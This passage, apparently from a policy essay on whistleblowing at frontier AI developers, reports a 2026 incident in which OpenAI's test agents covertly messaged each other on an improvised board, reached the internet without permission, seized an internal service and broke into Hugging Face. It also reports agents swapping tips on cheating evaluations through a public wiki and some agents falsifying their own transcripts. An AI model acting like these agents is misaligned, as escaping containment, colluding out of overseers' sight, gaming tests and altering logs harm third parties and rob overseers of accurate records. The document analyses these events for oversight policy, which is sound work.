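Even in the last row's case, an employee can report that a company is overstating what it knows when it calls its model safe in conditions it never tested. But the report can't show whether the model is safe in those conditions. Someone has to test that, and for some conditions nobody has yet designed a good test. Suppose a developer's systems contain ten serious flaws and its staff know of four. Awards and legal protection can help officials learn of those four, but only research and testing can uncover the rest.

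### What OpenAI's staff had seen before the July 2026 break-in

The attack on Hugging Face involved both known facts and a surprise. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to keep AI agents (models working through tasks on their own) away from the internet and from each other. OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both published on August 26, give the dates.

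| 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert; responders traced it to a hacking test that was using the message board, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
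| July 7 | Hacking tests resumed |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in; OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible |
| July 19–21 | A new alert led OpenAI to the connection; it told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21 |

OpenAI disclosed its part within about a day of discovering it, but some of its staff had seen warning signs eight weeks earlier. The leaders who handled the July 5 shutdown did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the signs could have triggered an earlier response.

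An early report might have led those leaders to keep the tests off. If they had known on July 5 that agents had been communicating and reaching the internet since May, they would have had a strong reason to wait until they understood why. Staff would only have needed to report that agents were already doing things the environment should have prevented. They would not have needed to predict an attack on another company, which probably nobody at OpenAI could have done in May.

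A report to the government would have had less chance of helping. Officials would have had 46 days to read, understand and act on a tip sent on May 26, and two weeks for one sent after the June alert. SB 53 sets no standard for test environments, so California had no obvious ground for stopping the tests. Officials got involved after the damage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August and that other states asked the company to preserve documents.

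The team that noticed the message board in May had information that didn't reach the people who needed it. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the team kept quiet out of fear, and neither an award nor a ban on retaliation fixes a failure to get information to the right people. Automated monitoring might fix it, since OpenAI says that the system it now uses to read its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

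Insiders could still provide information that outside experts could not. After the attack, OpenAI invited in two people from METR, the evaluation group, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organization. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI limited the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13, which left out what happened in May. It also excluded the company's investigation process and the later intrusion into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from the published report, although METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. The investigators could explain in detail what the agents did, but it would take employees to explain who at OpenAI had known about the message board and why on-call staff let the test continue in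 June.

Another incident supports the case for insider reporting much better. For about two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used a little-visited German programming wiki to exchange tips on cheating in their evaluations. They made more than 15,000 edits, according to independent researchers cited in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

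Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had already asked OpenAI whether it knew of incidents like the Hugging Face attack. Ryan says the company refused to answer. An employee could have told them in one sentence, and they could have followed up without technical knowledge because the wiki edits were public. An employee who knew when OpenAI discovered the edits could also have helped European officials check whether the company reported them on time. The AI Act gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident and two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki but would not say when.

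### Fewer human witnesses

Most frauds require people to carry them out, and any of those people could report the fraud. No human took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 of which used the message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the model mainly responsible.

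As agents take over more of a developer's work, fewer people will see any given part of it. In the earlier example, cutting the number who know from 20 to three lowered the chance of at least one report from 64% to 14%. To restore the 64%, an award or a better law would have to raise each of the three people's chance of reporting from 5% to 29%.

AI agents leave better records than people because they write out much of their reasoning and log their commands. One employee with access to the logs may therefore be able to learn more than a dozen bookkeepers at a fraudulent firm. But reading all of these records is difficult. The three investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long. Each investigator would have had to read about 72 a day to finish them all during their six days at OpenAI. They gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

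The records may also be false. Some of the agents looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale. An examiner who relies on a developer's logs could have the same problem the SEC had with Madoff's files, except that the company might not know the records were wrong. An employee who reported in good faith what the logs showed could also be mistaken.

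Small teams also make a whistleblower easier to identify. Suppose five people used a model and one of them had objected to the way the company tested it. If a regulator then asks about those tests, the company may think the objector is ten times as likely as any one of the others to have tipped off the regulator, which means a 71% chance that it was the objector. Warning a manager first is usually the quickest way to get a danger fixed, and the SEC rewards it, but at a secretive laboratory it also tells the company whom to suspect.

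Developers have a legitimate reason to keep teams small and separate, since fewer people can then steal a model. After the July attack, OpenAI restricted access to the weights of the model responsible (weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it). Such restrictions also leave fewer potential witnesses. A supervisor could partly make up for this by inspecting every secretive project on a schedule. This would also help protect whistleblowers, because an inspection would not reveal that someone had reported the project.

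### Exit agreements and the right to warn

An employee who knows of a danger still has to decide to report it. In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign extremely broad nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements or lose equity they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold explain that the terms would have indefinitely barred former staff from criticizing the company, even when they relied only on public facts.

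Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues put the vested equity he risked at nearly $2 million. After the press coverage, OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the terms. Kokotajlo's refusal is unusually good evidence about motive, because he had no prospect of an award and expected to lose a lot of money to stay free to speak. But the agreements seem to have kept others quiet, since people had been signing them for some time before the public learned of them.

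In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws were of little use because many of the risks they feared involved conduct that was not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism, to set up an anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and independent experts, and to tolerate public warnings when other routes failed. The four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

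In their complaint to the SEC that July, lawyers for OpenAI employees alleged that staff had to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and had to waive any whistleblower award. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. If the allegation was right, a researcher who read the contract literally would have concluded that a tip to the SEC was forbidden and would earn nothing, so a larger award would have made no difference. The rule against impeding whistleblowers is meant to prevent this, but it helps only employees who know about it or have a lawyer to tell them.

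### The dismissals of October 2026

After signing the White House Accord, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was METR's technical contact. Their colleague Jasmine Wang was a program manager.

OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and called the researchers' conduct a breach of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI also told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*,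 that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the details.

The three published a four-page letter on October 8 and separate accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak says the company told him orally, not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He says communicating with METR was his job. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. She says she was given the access for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. According to Koch and his co-authors, Wang also says she opened one of the executive's emails by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much with outside safety organizations. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three also deny leaking concerns about how hard OpenAI's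 Astra model is to monitor, which The Information had reported on September 1.

An outsider can't tell who is right. OpenAI has published no evidence for the violations, but a company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, including safety staff. The researchers' accounts are specific, but the researchers are also defending their reputations. Someone with the power to demand the messages and the investigation file could probably settle much of the dispute.

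Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they give other employees reason to fear reporting a concern. If OpenAI punished the researchers for their contact with METR, reporting is dangerous. If the researchers broke a rule, employees who have not seen the evidence can't tell what the rule forbids and will avoid anything close to it. The letter says current employees are already afraid to speak up. It also expresses fear that OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access.

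Legal protection might not have helped Korbak or Balesni even if their version of events is correct. SB 53 and Grassley's bill protect reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators such as METR. If governments want developers' staff to speak candidly to outside evaluators, including the assessors in OpenAI's new pilot, they will have to protect those reports too.

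### A warning with nothing to inspect

Coxon's resignation drew far more attention than any of these disputes. On September 8, 2026, the 27-year-old announced in seven posts on X that he was leaving Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He said that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing toward AI that could improve itself. The blogger paddo counted 169 million views within five days (*I Agree With Jacob*, 2026).

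The posts revealed much about what AI researchers believe but very little about what any company had done. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. Anthropic was not hiding the opinion that Coxon made famous. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", as Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reported.

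An examiner could have done little with the interview, because it contained no test to look up, no log to request, and no misleading statement to compare with a record. At most, it suggests questions to ask any developer, such as which steps in its oversight process it has shortened this year and how often its models show that they recognize a test. The anonymous employees who told Reuters about the German wiki had a much smaller audience, but an examiner could have checked their story in an afternoon.

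The warning was more useful to legislators, who can act on a general danger without proving that anyone broke a rule. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. Their ideas ranged from a mandatory "kill switch" to a special committee on AI, but House Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency. One senior Democrat said privately, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. In New York, City Council Speaker Julie Menin asked Coxon to testify on October 5 as the council considered its own AI bills, according to *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026).

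No SEC-style program would have paid Coxon, and it is hard to see how one could. His warning led to no fine, repair or finding of a violation that an agency could credit to him, though lawmakers or a court might decide years later that the warning was right.

### The award that would break even

By the formula used earlier, the award that makes reporting just worthwhile is the personal cost, c, minus the value of a clear conscience, m, all divided by the chance of success, p:

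(c − m) / p

The table is for a researcher who earns $557,000 a year, the median that Gitau and colleagues cite for Anthropic's engineers, and holds $2 million in equity, about what Kokotajlo risked. The researcher believes there is a 50% chance that the company will retaliate. Conscience is left out for now. In the first two rows, the researcher is out of work for two years. In the third, the researcher never returns to a leading AI company and spends ten years in a job that pays $250,000.

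| What retaliation would cost | Average loss (c) | Award needed if p = 5% | Award needed if p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years' pay | $557,000 | $11 million | $1.1 million |
| Two years' pay and the equity | $1.6 million | $31 million | $3.1 million |
| Ten years of lower pay and the equity | $2.5 million | $51 million | $5.1 million |

If the whistleblower's share is 30%, the $31 million award in the middle row requires about $104 million in penalties, which is 104 maximum penalties under SB 53. If p were 50%, 11 maximum penalties would be enough. The EU's maximum fine on Anthropic is large enough to fund any award in the table. The table's figures are probably too low for long-serving staff, because AI companies' shares have risen steeply since 2024. When p is 5%, each additional $1 million of equity at risk adds $10 million to the award needed.

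The researcher counts the personal cost, c, in full but multiplies the award by p, the 5% chance of receiving it. Lowering c by $100,000 therefore has the same effect as raising the award by $2 million. A legal defense fund, a secure visa or a ban on canceling vested equity would be far cheaper than an equally effective increase in awards, at least until the agency becomes good enough to raise p. If p were 50%, lowering c by $100,000 would have the same effect as raising the award by only $200,000.

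Equity slightly discourages reporting even when nobody retaliates, because a scandal lowers the value of the shares. If a successful report cut the company's value by 10%, a researcher with a $2 million stake would lose $200,000. At a 5% chance of success, the expected loss is $10,000. The risk of losing the whole stake to retaliation matters much more. A stock market listing should reduce that risk, since employees who can sell their vested shares have less equity for the company to take away.

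Vesting dates can also affect when staff report a danger. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, and told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. He kept equity in OpenAI, which he had criticized just as harshly. A colleague with the same fears and a large grant due to vest in March would have a good financial reason to wait until April, and a danger that lasts a few weeks may have passed by then.

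### Conscience and former staff

Many insiders would report without this money. If Kokotajlo thought he would lose his whole stake, he must have valued his freedom to speak at close to $2 million. A researcher in the middle row would need no award if she valued a clear conscience at $1.6 million. If she valued it at $1 million, she would need $11 million instead of $31 million at a 5% chance of success. Moral motives were also by far the most common among the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample.

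The OpenAI employees who spoke to Reuters about the wiki took a risk for no pay, so staff at frontier developers evidently do talk. Journalists can publish within days and don't need to find a broken rule first, but neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill protects conversations with them. A regulator that wants to hear from the same people has to be nearly as easy to reach as a journalist and about as discreet.

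Former employees have less to lose, as their share of the names on the Right to Warn letter suggests. They have already given up the salary, and if their equity has vested and the company can't cancel it, they mainly risk their chance of working in the industry again. A young researcher could still lose a lot that way, but former employees in this position avoid most of the loss in the middle row.

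However, what former employees know goes out of date. An engineer who left OpenAI at the end of April would have known how the company built its test environment, but not that agents began exchanging messages in it two weeks later. An engineer who left in June could have described the messages, but would have had only a few weeks to get an official to act. Old information is enough to punish a false statement or prove that a company hid an incident, but preventing an accident usually requires information from someone who still works there.

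Former staff may also struggle to prove what they say. They no longer have access to the logs, and they could face a claim of theft if they took copies when they left. Often the best they can do is tell officials which record to demand, so an agency without the power to demand it would gain little from their help.

### Trade secrets and model weights

Reporting dangers could also expose what developers most need to protect. Grassley's bill would not protect a disclosure to a competitor, but officials who receive a report could leak it or lose it to hackers. A tip about weak security has to describe the weakness, so an office that collected such tips from every frontier developer would hold a list of ways to attack them all, which foreign intelligence services would want. A small government office would probably be easier to break into than OpenAI, where, according to Axios, the company's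 own agents read 956 secrets stored on its systems during the July incident, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

Most useful reports don't need to contain much that is secret. An employee can report that a company skipped a test or hid an incident by giving a date, a project name and the location of a record. The agency can then demand the record and decide how to store it. Officials almost never need a copy of a model's weights, because they can examine the model on the developer's premises, as METR's team did. OpenAI let that team see more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning in the team's public report, which still describes in detail what happened.

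An employee can't always judge which details are safe to disclose. Balesni says he took out the sensitive details, but OpenAI still dismissed him for mishandling sensitive information. An agency could reduce this uncertainty by publishing a short first-contact form that doesn't ask for code, weights or descriptions of unrepaired flaws, and by arranging a secure meeting for anything further. Congress could then protect anyone who used the form as directed, so that a developer could not treat the first message as a leak.
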